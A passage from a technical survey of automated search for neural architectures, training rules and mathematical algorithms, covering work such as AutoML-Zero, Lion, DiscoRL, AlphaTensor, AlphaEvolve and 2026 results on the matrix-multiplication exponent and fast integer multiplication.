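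A newer NVIDIA method drops the simple sum. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), from October 2026, describes how the company cut a model for text and images from 120 to 74 billion weights with a method called Star Elastic. A small network, the router, learns which parts of the original to keep while the smaller model learns to imitate it. The router's training objective has the form

L = L_imitation + λ · L_budget,

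where L_budget penalizes a model that misses the target size and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Only the imitation term trains the smaller model's weights. Since parts are chosen and trained together, the method can in principle take account of how they interact. The target size comes from the memory the model will need in use, and the parts still come from the original model.

### Hybrid models

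Self-attention needs more computation and memory as a text grows, because each new token is compared with all the earlier ones, whose keys and values must be stored. Hybrid models keep attention in some layers and use less demanding operations in others. Jet-Nemotron, which Gu, Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA presented in 2025, starts from a trained transformer and keeps its feed-forward weights. The researchers used a search to determine which layers need full attention. The rest use linear attention, which summarizes earlier tokens in a fixed amount of memory. The researchers compared existing linear-attention blocks and then designed an improved one themselves. The resulting model generates text much faster than ordinary transformers of similar accuracy, especially when the text is long.

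*STAR* (2024), from the company Liquid AI, searches a wider family of layers that all have the form

y = T(x) · x,

where the matrix T depends on the input x. In self-attention, for example, T contains the attention shares. STAR writes a network as a string of whole numbers, which evolution can edit. At the top level, one number stands for each layer's type. That number expands into others that specify how the layer works, including how it computes T from the input. The searches aimed at quality alone, or at quality together with a smaller model or less memory for earlier tokens.

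One edit in this notation can turn an attention layer into a convolution, but people supplied both the notation and the numbered options. STAR could combine those options into a layer that has no established name, so its search space is less restrictive than Puzzle's menu. Liquid AI's later LFM2 models, designed for phones and laptops, are more conventional because they combine two kinds of layer that were already in common use, with short convolutions in most layers and attention in the others. The company chose this combination through a search that measured speed on real devices.

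NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) also reports a gain in quality. When the search aimed for the best use of a given number of weights, its hybrid was over 1.21 per cent more accurate on commonsense questions than all the comparison models with about 500 million weights, and its perplexity was at least 0.74 lower. Not all of the final models' quality comes from the search, because they also use a weight-normalization method that people simplified from an earlier one. *LLMForge* (2026) continues the work on small devices by fitting a language model's architecture to the hardware that will run it.

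These hybrids recombine existing kinds of layers, and the useful discovery is mostly how much attention a model can do without and where to keep it. That knowledge can be worth a great deal of money. None of the searches replaced a central mechanism in the way the transformer's designers did when they removed recurrence.

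## Searches for learning algorithms: AutoML-Zero, Lion and DiscoRL

An architecture search designs a network but usually leaves its training procedure to people. Three projects at Google and Google DeepMind searched for the training procedure. AutoML-Zero (2020) started from empty programs, Lion (2023) came from a search that started with the most popular hand-designed training rule, and DiscoRL (2025) is a learned rule for training agents from rewards. People contributed very different amounts to each search, so comparing the three gives some idea of how the human contribution affects what a search finds.

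### AutoML-Zero: starting from empty programs

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, tried to remove as much human design from the search space as they could. Each candidate is a short program with three functions. Setup runs once and prepares the memory, for example by setting the starting weights. Predict receives an example and writes its answer to a fixed place in memory. Learn receives the correct answer and may change anything in memory. During training the computer runs Predict and then Learn on each example, and during testing it runs only Predict.

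The functions contain instructions from a list of 65 operations on numbers, vectors and matrices. Real and colleagues chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as addition, sines, matrix multiplication and drawing random numbers. They left out derivatives. Networks normally learn by gradient descent, which uses derivatives to calculate how each weight affects the error, so a program had to build this method from the operations on the list.

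The search used ageing evolution, as in the earlier work on image networks, but started with a population of empty programs. Each mutation inserted or deleted one instruction, changed one argument of an instruction, or replaced all the instructions in one function with random ones. Replacing a whole function is a large random jump, and presumably it seldom helps once the function contains much working code.

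Real and colleagues first measured how rare good programs are. They generated data from a simple formula, either u · x (linear) or u · x + a (affine), and searched for programs that learned it better than a hand-written reference. The search had to find the whole algorithm in some tests and only the learning part in others. They made these tests easier by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing each function's length to that of a known solution.

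| Task | Random programs per success | Success rate of evolution, as a multiple of random search |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, learning part only | 10⁶ | 2.9 |
| Linear, whole algorithm | 10⁷ | 5.6 |
| Affine, learning part only | 10⁹ | 150 |
| Affine, whole algorithm | 10¹² | 23,000 |

On the hardest task, evolution still needed about 40 million programs per success, but random search needed a trillion. A simplified example shows why the gap grows. Suppose a program needs ten particular instructions, and a random instruction is right one time in 16. Random search has to get all ten right at once, which takes about 16¹⁰ (1.1 trillion) attempts. If each correct instruction improved the score by itself, a search that kept its improvements would need only about 160 attempts. Real programs lie between these two cases, because many instructions are useful only in combination. Random search did far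 better in the cell-based image spaces, which people had set up so that good designs were common.

A harder test used data from small neural networks with random weights. Random search found no solutions. When the data came from only one such network, evolution produced a program that contained that network's weights. With data from up to 100 networks, memorising no longer worked, and evolution produced a two-layer network together with correct code for training it by gradient descent. However, the allowed operations were only those that such a network needs, and people had again fixed the length of each function.

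### What evolved from nothing

The main experiment lifted these restrictions. Each task was to distinguish two classes of small images, such as two kinds of object from CIFAR-10, after a random projection had reduced each image to between 8 and 256 numbers. The search ran for five days on 10,000 processor cores. Real and colleagues wrote in a competition entry about the work that a single experiment evaluated a trillion algorithms.

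In the run that the paper traces in detail, familiar ideas appeared in roughly this order:

1. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, but does not learn.
2. A flawed form of gradient descent for that model, and then a correct one.
3. Various improvements, including better learning rates (the size of each adjustment), ReLU, random starting weights and gradient normalization, which gives every adjustment the same overall length.
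4. Multiplicative interactions between inputs, at first with flawed gradient descent and later with a correct version.

The best program does not use ReLU. It adds random noise u to the input x to get a = x + u, subtracts the same noise to get b = x − u, and computes

o = aᵀWb,

which multiplies every number in a by every number in b and weights each product. If y\* is the correct answer and y the predicted probability, the gradient is g = (y\* − y) · abᵀ, and the program divides g by its length. For testing, it uses the sum of all the weight matrices from training, which gives the same classifications as their average.

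Real and colleagues then tuned the constants in this program and compared it with two hand-designed methods on full-size images. They gave the hand-designed methods as much computation for tuning as the search and its tuning had used. The table shows accuracy in per cent on two-class tasks.

| Images | Linear model | Two-layer network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 84.1 |
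| SVHN (house numbers) | 59.6 | 85.1 | 88.1 |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 76.4 | 78.4 | 80.8 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 97.9 | 98.2 | 98.6 |

The gains carried over to datasets the search had not used. But the baseline, a plain two-layer network, was far behind the image networks of 2020. The search could not have produced a convolutional network, because its programs had no way to express one. The result also depended on luck, since the best program beat the two-layer network on new small tasks in only 13 of 20 runs.

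The competition entry lists human precedents for all the main techniques. Weight averaging, for example, goes back to at least 1992. In a post about the project, Real and Liang (2020) wrote that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms".

A separate set of runs started with the two-layer network instead of empty programs, and these produced the least familiar result. On tasks with ten classes, 24 of 30 runs set the learning rate to a function of the average weight, such as sin(|mean W|), compared with none of 30 control runs with two classes. Real and colleagues did not know why. They also describe evolved programs in which an expression happened to equal a good learning rate on the search tasks but failed on others, and this may be another example. Other changes were standard remedies. With few training examples, 8 of 30 runs added noise inside the network, compared with none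 of 30 controls. With little training time, all 30 runs made the learning rate shrink during training, compared with 3 of 30 controls.

Even here, people supplied a good deal. They decided that a learning algorithm has three functions, sees one example at a time, and must do well on examples it has not trained on. They also chose the operations, including the maximum needed for ReLU and the step function that is ReLU's derivative. After the search, they removed redundant code, worked out what the rest did, and replaced some accidental expressions with tunable constants.

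The main run is fairly good evidence against a large jump. A flawed version of gradient descent was already useful before the search found the corrected one, so the search could reach a learning algorithm through a chain of working programs. However, this took a great deal of computation, an amount that Jeong and colleagues described in 2026 as prohibitive.

### Lion: starting from the standard method

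Lion is an optimizer, the part of a learning algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for programs that take a weight, its gradient and two memory variables, and return the change to the weight. The programs could use 45 mathematical functions and any number of statements. A random search of more than two million programs found nothing nearly as good as AdamW, the usual optimizer for large networks, so they started their evolutionary search from 1,000 copies of AdamW, much as the searches for better transformers had started from the transformer.

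Each run generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but trained only 20,000 to 30,000 of them, because most of the others were equivalent to earlier ones. Evolution clearly beat random search and a search that changed only AdamW's constants, even though those two had four times as much computation. It therefore found more than better constants for AdamW. The complete search took about 3,000 TPU-days.

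The programs trained small networks for at most 20 minutes, but the intended uses were more than 10,000 times larger. Many programs that kept improving on the small tasks began to do worse on larger ones. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on tasks about 10 and then 100 times larger, and kept those that still beat the baseline.

By the end of a run, about 70 per cent of the statements in a program had no effect on its output. Chen and colleagues allowed these unused statements on purpose. A mutation changes only one statement, but several unused statements can accumulate without harming the score, and a later mutation can bring them all into use at once. In principle, evolution can therefore make a change with many parts without passing through worse designs. But the score doesn't guide the search while the unused parts accumulate, so a large and intricate change would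 still need a lot of luck.

### From the winning program to Lion

After automatic removal of the unused statements, the core of the winning program was

m = 0.101 · g + 0.899 · v, update = m / √(m²), v = −0.109 · g + 1.109 · m,

where g is the gradient and v is a running memory. Dividing a number by the square root of its own square leaves only its sign, so the update is always +1 or −1. Chen and colleagues recognised this and replaced the expression with a sign function. They also removed two functions applied to the gradient, an arcsine and a limit on its size, after finding that neither improved the results, and deleted a hyperbolic cosine whose result the program never used.

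Chen and colleagues also simplified the memory. Substituting the first equation into the third gives v = 0.003 · g + 0.997 · v, a single running average. Rounding the constants to 0.9 and 1.1 changes 0.997 to 0.99, the value they adopted. The rounded version averages over roughly the last 100 gradients and the exact one over roughly the last 330, so this default setting is partly a human choice.

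Here are the two rules side by side, where η is the learning rate, w is the weight, and λ controls weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. This version of AdamW omits the correction for the first few steps and the small constant that prevents division by zero.

| Step | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Average for this step | m ← 0.9m + 0.1g | c = 0.9m + 0.1g |
| Second memory | v ← 0.999v + 0.001g² | none |
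| Change the weight | w ← w − η(m/√v + λw) | w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw) |
| Update the memory | already done | m ← 0.99m + 0.01g |

Suppose w = 1, g = 0.2, m = 0.1 and v = 0.04, with no weight decay. AdamW and Lion both first compute 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11. AdamW divides this by √0.04 = 0.2 to get 0.55, and with a learning rate of 0.001 the weight becomes 0.99945. Lion keeps only the sign, +1. It usually needs a smaller learning rate, and with a rate of 0.0001 the weight becomes 0.9999. If m had been 0.01 because earlier gradients had mostly cancelled out, AdamW's value would have dropped from 0.55 to 0.145, but Lion's would still have been 1.

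Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one number per weight instead of two. It is also close to earlier work. People had used the signs of gradients since at least 1993, and signSGD, a hand-designed optimizer from 2018, has a version that takes the sign of a running average. Lion adds a separate average for the step, which gives the current gradient more weight than the stored average does. This addition improved accuracy in one of Chen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, where a sign rule with a single average reached 78.2 per cent, AdamW 78.9 and Lion 79.5.

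Lion differs from AdamW mainly in what goes under the square root, a change of a few program statements. It is also a refinement of a known design, the sign version with a running average. It doesn't look like a non-local jump from either.

### Lion's gains and later tests

Chen and colleagues reported that Lion improved ImageNet accuracy by up to two points for vision transformers trained from scratch, but by only 0.1 points for the older ResNet-50. In some tests Lion reached the same accuracy as AdamW with a fifth of the computation. Its advantage grew with the batch size, the number of examples the network processes before each change to its weights. On language models with up to 7.5 billion weights, trained on a large, high-quality dataset, Lion's perplexity was no better than that of Adafactor, a relative of AdamW that uses less memory, but Lion scored slightly higher on language tasks.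 Google also used Lion in a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements, whereas AutoML-Zero's programs were never tested in practical use.

Later comparisons by other researchers are less favourable. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared optimizers on a model with 124 million weights. Many beat AdamW in short runs, but in longer runs AdamW closed some of the gap, and the best optimizer was AdEMAMix, a hand-designed extension of Adam. Lion did benefit from larger batches, as Chen and colleagues had found.

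Such comparisons depend on how carefully researchers tune the baseline. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) examined published speed-ups over AdamW for Muon, a hand-designed optimizer, which ranged from about 1.1 to 2 times. According to the study, one of the higher estimates came from a comparison that used a notably low learning rate for AdamW. The same caution applies to Lion's early gains, although Chen and colleagues did tune the learning rate and weight decay of both optimizers.

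By 2026 Lion had not replaced AdamW. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) still describes Adam and AdamW as the standard for training language models. The stronger alternatives to AdamW are SOAP and Muon, which people designed. AdamW and Lion treat every weight separately, while SOAP and Muon use the matrix structure of a network's weights. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that both consistently beat AdamW at training models with several billion weights on trillions of tokens.

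Chen and colleagues had noted that their search space lacked the functions for building advanced second-order methods, which use information about how gradients change. They cite Shampoo, the basis of SOAP, as one example. Their search could not have found such a method however long it ran.

*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolutionary search that arrived at sign-based updates, though it kept some of Adam's other terms, and presents the result as independent support for the sign rule. The support is limited because Lion was already well known when the search began. The test runs during evolution also lasted only 500 steps, which may favour optimizers that respond quickly to recent gradients.

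### DiscoRL: learning a rule by gradient

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a game-playing program, has a policy that gives the probability of each action. Most hand-designed methods also train a value function, which predicts future reward, and use later predictions to correct earlier ones, a technique called bootstrapping. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2020 forerunner of DiscoRL, introduced a way to learn the rule that trains an agent, including what the agent should predict and how it should use the predictions. A rule learned only on toy tasks developed a form of bootstrapping, and agents trained with it played Atari games with some success. But for years, learned rules with little built-in structure did not outperform the best hand-designed ones.

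Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, applied the idea at a much larger scale. Each agent produces a policy π and two lists of numbers, y and z. The list y depends on the current situation, and z also depends on the action. People did not specify what y and z should mean. A second network, the meta-network, reads a stretch of the agent's experience and outputs a target for each of the three, written π̂, ŷ and ẑ. The agent then changes its own weights θ to reduce

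L(θ) = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_fixed,

where D measures how far an output is from its target. The last term trains some conventional predictions, including the value of each action, whose meaning people did define.

The meta-network's weights, η, are the learned part of the rule. If J(θ) is the reward an agent collects, the chain rule gives

∇_η J = (∂θ/∂η)ᵀ · ∇_θ J.

The right-hand side combines how changing the rule would alter the agent's weights with how changing those weights would alter its reward. The program runs many agents in different games, lets each learn for several updates, and adjusts η in the direction that would have increased their rewards. People fixed the form of the loss, the structure of both networks, the value predictions and the method for estimating these gradients. The search determined the targets, and therefore what the agents learned to predict.

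The rule learned from 57 Atari games outperformed all existing rules on those games. It also beat strong hand-designed methods on games not used in the search, which are a better test of a general learning method. These included ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. A rule learned from a wider range of 103 games and other environments did better on tests outside Atari.

Oh and colleagues also examined what y and z had come to represent, and found that these predictions carried information about events some way ahead, such as large rewards and moments when the policy would be uncertain which action to take. They describe this as a new kind of prediction. It is probably the best case for space expansion among the three projects, although people had supplied y and z as empty lists and included them in the loss.

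### More given, or less

| | AutoML-Zero | Lion | DiscoRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Empty programs | AdamW | Meta-network with random weights |
| Main human structure | Three functions and simple operations | Form of an optimizer and mathematical functions | Form of the loss, value predictions and network structures |
| Search strategy | Evolution | Evolution | Gradient |
| Result | Mostly known techniques | A variant of known optimizers | New predictions within a familiar framework |
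| Performance | Beat a simple two-layer network | Often beat AdamW, with mixed later results | Beat leading hand-designed rules |

AutoML-Zero and Lion suggest a trade-off in choosing where a search starts. AutoML-Zero's search began with almost nothing, so it spent most of its effort rediscovering decades of existing work rather than adding to it. Lion's search began with a very good optimizer and produced something engineers could use, but the result stayed close to existing methods.

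DiscoRL only partly fits this pattern. Its meta-network began with random weights, yet the resulting rule was competitive and included predictions that people had not designed. One reason may be that people had put their knowledge into the framework instead of the starting rule. Even before the meta-network was trained, the agent had a policy, a value estimate and a sensible way of moving towards targets, whereas evolution in AutoML-Zero had to build nearly all such structure.

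The search strategy probably also mattered. Evolutionary search uses only each mutated program's score, while a gradient estimates which direction of change would help for every weight in the meta-network. DiscoRL also learned on the full Atari games, while the other two searches used small substitute tasks. Nobody has varied these factors separately across the three projects, so their relative importance is uncertain. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that the field had severely lacked comparisons between different ways of learning such algorithms.

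DiscoRL's gradient search takes small steps, so even the least familiar of these results required no non-local jump in the notation the program used. A network can represent a gradual transition between two learning rules, whereas a half-finished change to a program often breaks it. DARTS had made architecture search gradual in a similar way, by mixing operations instead of choosing between them. The disadvantage is that DiscoRL's rule is a learned meta-network with many weights and no program statements to simplify. Chen and colleagues could read their winning program, remove what it did not need and recognise a sign function.

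## Searches for mathematical algorithms: AlphaTensor, AlphaEvolve and the Fourier transform

Searches for networks and training rules rely on noisy scores, but a computer can often check a mathematical algorithm exactly. For example, it can verify that a method for multiplying matrices is correct and count its steps. Since 2022 researchers have searched for such methods with reinforcement learning, random walks, and code evolution, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and a scoring program selects among them. The largest improvements came in 2026 from language models that worked out new methods and their proofs.

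### Matrix multiplication as a sum of tensors

To multiply two matrices, or tables of numbers, one combines each row of the first with each column of the second. If a and b are 2×2 matrices, the top right entry of the result is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, which makes eight. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven. Two of his products are

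p = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and q = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂.

The sum of p and q is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, because the a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel. The method saves a multiplication overall because other entries of the result reuse p and q.

All methods of this kind have the same form. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of entries of a by a weighted sum of entries of b, and each output is a weighted sum of the products. Let T(i, j, k) be 1 if the i-th entry of a times the j-th entry of b belongs in output k, and 0 otherwise. The method is correct exactly when

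T(i, j, k) = Σ_r u_r(i) · v_r(j) · w_r(k).

T is a tensor, here a three-dimensional table of numbers. Each term on the right is a simple tensor, built from three lists of weights, and requires one multiplication. Finding a faster method therefore means writing T as a sum of fewer simple tensors. For 2×2 matrices, T has 64 entries, eight of which are 1. The school method uses one term for each 1, while Strassen's method uses seven terms that overlap and partly cancel.

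The saving grows with size because the entries of a matrix can be matrices. To multiply two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, a program can halve their dimensions ten times and use Strassen's method at every level. It then needs 7¹⁰ multiplications, about 282 million, compared with 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, for the standard method. For matrices with n rows and columns, the number of multiplications in Strassen's method grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81. Mathematicians use ω for the lowest exponent that any method can approach.

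### AlphaTensor and the flip graph

Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind turned the problem into a one-player game in 2022. Their program, AlphaTensor, starts with the table T and subtracts one simple tensor per move until every entry is zero, scoring higher the fewer moves it needs. A neural network suggests moves and a tree search explores the moves that could follow, much as in DeepMind's earlier programs for chess and Go. The researchers allowed only whole-number weights from −2 to 2, but a move for 4×4 matrices has 48 weights, so there are still 5⁴⁸, or more than 10³³, possible moves. They also trained the network on artificial examples made by adding random simple tensors together, so that each example had a known solution.

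| Matrices | Arithmetic | Earlier record | AlphaTensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4 | Modulo 2 | 49 | 47 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | Modulo 2 | 98 | 96 |
| 3×4 by 4×5 | Ordinary | 48 | 47 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | Ordinary | 80 | 76 |

The earlier record of 49, which had stood for half a century, comes from using Strassen's method twice. AlphaTensor's 47 holds only modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. A list of 47 terms that shares little with Strassen's 49 looks like a good candidate for a large jump.

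Within days, Kauers and Moosbauer, mathematicians in Linz, reduced the 96 multiplications to 95. They started from AlphaTensor's solution and changed it by small steps that they called flips. If two terms have the same first list u, then

u⊗v⊗w + u⊗v′⊗w′ = u⊗(v + v′)⊗w + u⊗v′⊗(w′ − w),

where ⊗ joins three lists into a simple tensor. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives u⊗v′⊗w once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is unchanged and the method stays correct. The number of terms doesn't change either. But now and then a flip produces two terms that agree in two of their three lists, and these merge into one:

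u⊗v⊗w + u⊗v⊗w′ = u⊗v⊗(w + w′).

The search makes random flips until such a merger becomes possible, then continues from the shorter sum. Kauers and Moosbauer called the network of methods connected by these steps the flip graph. Their random walks also started from the school method for 4×4 matrices, which has 64 terms, and reached 47 terms modulo 2. A long series of local edits, none of which adds a multiplication, can therefore lead from the school method to AlphaTensor's best-known number. The walks need not arrive at AlphaTensor's own solution, since many different methods have 47 terms.

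In a notation where each weight can vary freely, changing a single weight almost always makes the method compute the wrong answer. Nearly every correct method is then isolated from the others, and moving between them takes a jump. A flip changes several weights together in a way that keeps the method correct, so small steps may connect those same methods. People supplied the knowledge of how to do this when they wrote down the identity. The walk still isn't strictly a hill climb, because most flips improve nothing, and a search that accepted only strict improvements would never start.

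Moosbauer and Poole later extended the idea by considering only methods with a certain symmetry, so that a single edit changes several related terms together. In 2025 their search, which used no neural network, lowered the 5×5 record for ordinary arithmetic from 97 multiplications to 93 and the 6×6 record from 160 to 153.

### AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. A person provides a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a scoring function. AlphaEvolve then repeats the following loop:

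1. It picks a parent program and a few other good programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes changes to the parent's code.
3. The scoring function runs the new program.
4. The database stores the program with its score, and favours a mixture of high scores and variety when it picks the next parents.

For matrix multiplication, DeepMind's researchers gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that searches for lists of terms by gradient descent, and AlphaEvolve edited that program rather than the lists themselves. The final version found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 49. Across the 54 matrix sizes that Novikov and colleagues tested, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in 38, improved on it in 14 and fell short in two. For 5×5 matrices, it only matched the 93 multiplications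 from the flip graph.

The improved search program had a different optimizer, starting weights and error function, among other changes. Novikov and colleagues counted 15 successive mutations that led to it, although the result could pass for a redesign. As with Lion and Primer, a series of edits turned a good human-written program into a better one.

Shmuel Winograd had published a method with 48 multiplications by 1968, and Abraham Waksman published one with 46 in 1970, although press reports often presented AlphaEvolve's 48 as the first advance since 1969. Both earlier methods rely on the rule that xy = yx, which matrices don't obey, so unlike Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's, they cannot be applied to blocks. Within weeks of AlphaEvolve's result, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic found a version with 48 multiplications that needs no complex numbers.

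AlphaEvolve also did useful engineering. It found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers, on average, about 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity. It also made one routine used to train Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by about 1 per cent. These improvements to particular routines were mostly tuning, but they are worth a lot at Google's scale.

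### How much the evolutionary loop contributes

Code evolution systems have many parts, and for some time nobody had compared them with much simpler methods. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two simple baselines against code evolution on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work, with $20 of language-model use for each method on each problem. AlphaEvolve is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same type from Sakana AI. The first baseline samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. The second generates a batch of programs, adds a random selection of those that ran without errors to the model's prompt, and generates another batch. Neither baseline selects programs by score during the search.

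Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Five of the problems show the range of results. AlphaEvolve's figures are for reference only, since it probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
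| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Largest smallest triangle (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

In two of the "matches", every method reached the same value, so independent sampling was strictly better on only two problems. Each problem also had only one ShinkaEvolve run, because the runs were expensive. On the sphere problem, AlphaEvolve did far better than every other method. Gideoni and colleagues observe that a language model's first answers to that problem usually don't build on known constructions. Step-by-step improvement should help in such a case.

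The hints and problem formulations people supplied mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains expert hints, such as putting larger circles near the centre and smaller ones at the edges. It reached its published result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. The effect of human input is clearer for the uncertainty inequality. Earlier mathematicians had a bound of 0.3523, which all the searches improved to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem themselves so that the programs searched a larger class of functions and could optimize them more easily. With the same $20 budget, every method then reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as under the old formulation.

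The formulation set that ceiling, much as the search spaces limited the DARTS and einspace results. Independent sampling from a language model is also very different from the blind random search of the earlier sections, because the model has already learned from a great deal of mathematics and code. Even this simple baseline therefore benefits from prior information about which programs are likely to be good.

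Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) argue in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* that sampling needs one addition, which is to keep the best program found so far and sample edits of it. Their method samples 64 or 512 edits from the model at a time, and the best edit replaces the current program if it is at least as good. Accepting ties lets the search move between equally good candidates, as a random walk on the flip graph does. The method keeps no database of earlier programs and does not try to preserve variety.

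| Problem | AlphaEvolve | Hill Sampling | Best earlier published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.635863 | 2.635983085 | 2.635983077 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380923 | 0.380898 | 0.380876 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.21 |

The circle-packing record took 14 rounds of 512 edits and less than five hours on eight GPUs. It beats the previous record in the ninth digit, so the searches have probably all found much the same packing. Beck and colleagues say that the baselines of Gideoni and colleagues do worse on all three problems, but both baselines scored higher than Hill Sampling on sums and differences. The two groups used different language models, so any close comparison is doubtful. On that problem, Beck and colleagues also found no significant difference between their own methods, and Hill Sampling reached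 its best score after only two rounds.

Still, Hill Sampling clearly beat repeated sampling on circle packing, so keeping the best program helps on at least some problems. The advice about hints is less settled, because removing them made no difference to Hill Sampling's best score on circle packing but made it much worse on the overlap problem.

A hill climb matches much more elaborate systems, which suggests that a search doesn't need to pass through worse programs on these problems. But the climb is local only in that it always starts from the current best program. A single edit can be large, because a language model may rewrite the whole program in one proposal.

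### A new exponent for matrix multiplication

The records for small matrices don't improve the known bound on ω. A method with 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices gives an exponent of log₄ 47, about 2.78. Theorists had already reached about 2.37, with methods that are faster only for matrices far too large to use in practice. Their progress had become very slow, with the exponent falling from 2.371339 in 2025 to 2.371177 in 2026.

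On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from an unreleased model. One of them lowers the exponent of matrix multiplication to 9/4, or 2.25. In his blog post *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) describes the approach as completely different from the one behind the earlier records. Those records came from refining a starting identity that Coppersmith and Winograd published in 1990, while OpenAI's proof starts from identities for multiplying polynomials.

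The original proof shows that fast methods exist without constructing them. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit construction, which makes the central trick easier to see. Suppose the polynomial A has to be multiplied by each of P₁, …, P_{c+1}. Instead of multiplying them separately, form the c combinations E_j = P_j − z·P_{j+1}, multiply each one by A, and add the results with suitable shifts:

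Σ_j z^(j−1) · A · E_j = A·P₁ − z^c · A·P_{c+1}.

The middle terms cancel. If c is large enough, A·P₁ contains only low powers of z and the last term contains only high ones, so both can be read off. The other products then follow one by one from the differences. This gives c + 1 products for c multiplications, but each combination is slightly longer than the original polynomials, and the extra length eliminates the gain.

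The decisive step puts part of another product, A·Q, in the gap between the low and high powers. It places one coefficient of the polynomial Q in each combination and marks these coefficients with an extra symbol, ε, so that they don't interfere with the other products. Now c multiplications give c + 1 complete products and a useful part of another, with no further increase in length. OpenAI's proof contains a version that gets three results from one multiplication, and Pass generalized it.

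Repeating the trick in many variables multiplies the gain. The same identity, with the roles of inputs and output exchanged, shrinks the matrices in all three dimensions. The exponent then comes as close as desired to

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

This is about 2.261 for c = 100 and 2.251 for c = 1,000, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows. The method is what theorists call galactic, meaning its hidden constants are far too large for practical use.

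Several ingredients are old. The marking symbol goes back to work by Bini and others around 1980, and OpenAI's original argument uses a framework that Strassen published in 1988. But the method replaces the starting identity used by the existing record-holders and most of what follows from it. The latest refinement of the 1990 identity lowered the bound on ω by less than 0.0002, while the new approach lowered it by 0.12. On November 24 OpenAI also proved that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that this refutes an old conjecture that ω is 2, which would have made multiplying two large matrices hardly slower than writing them out.

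### The Fourier transform in fewer than n log n steps

The Fourier transform turns N samples of a signal into the strengths of N frequencies. Computing it directly takes about N² operations. The fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes about N log N. For a million samples, that means roughly 20 million operations instead of a trillion. The fastest methods for multiplying very long whole numbers also use the transform. A program treats the digits as samples, transforms both numbers, multiplies the results position by position, transforms the product back and carries any excess to the next digit.

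The October release included methods that do both jobs in slightly fewer than n log n steps. Harvey (2026) discusses the multiplication method in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*. Harvey co-developed the previous record holder, an n log n algorithm published in 2021, and most experts had believed that this bound could not be improved. The new algorithm takes on the order of n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, with ε = 2⁻¹⁸² in the first version. Although ε is tiny, Harvey calls the improvement "gobsmackingly enormous". All the progress between 1971 and 2021 had removed a factor of log log n, which is smaller than any fixed positive power of log n when n is large enough.

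The programmer Vitalik Buterin (2026) explains the multiplication method in *What AI math is like*. The method starts with a transform whose length is a product of different primes. For length 15, it puts value number x in row x mod 3 and column x mod 5 of a 3×5 grid. Transforms of length 3 down the columns and length 5 along the rows then give the complete transform. With more primes, the grid has more dimensions. Known algorithms break each prime-length transform into simple steps that combine two values at a time.

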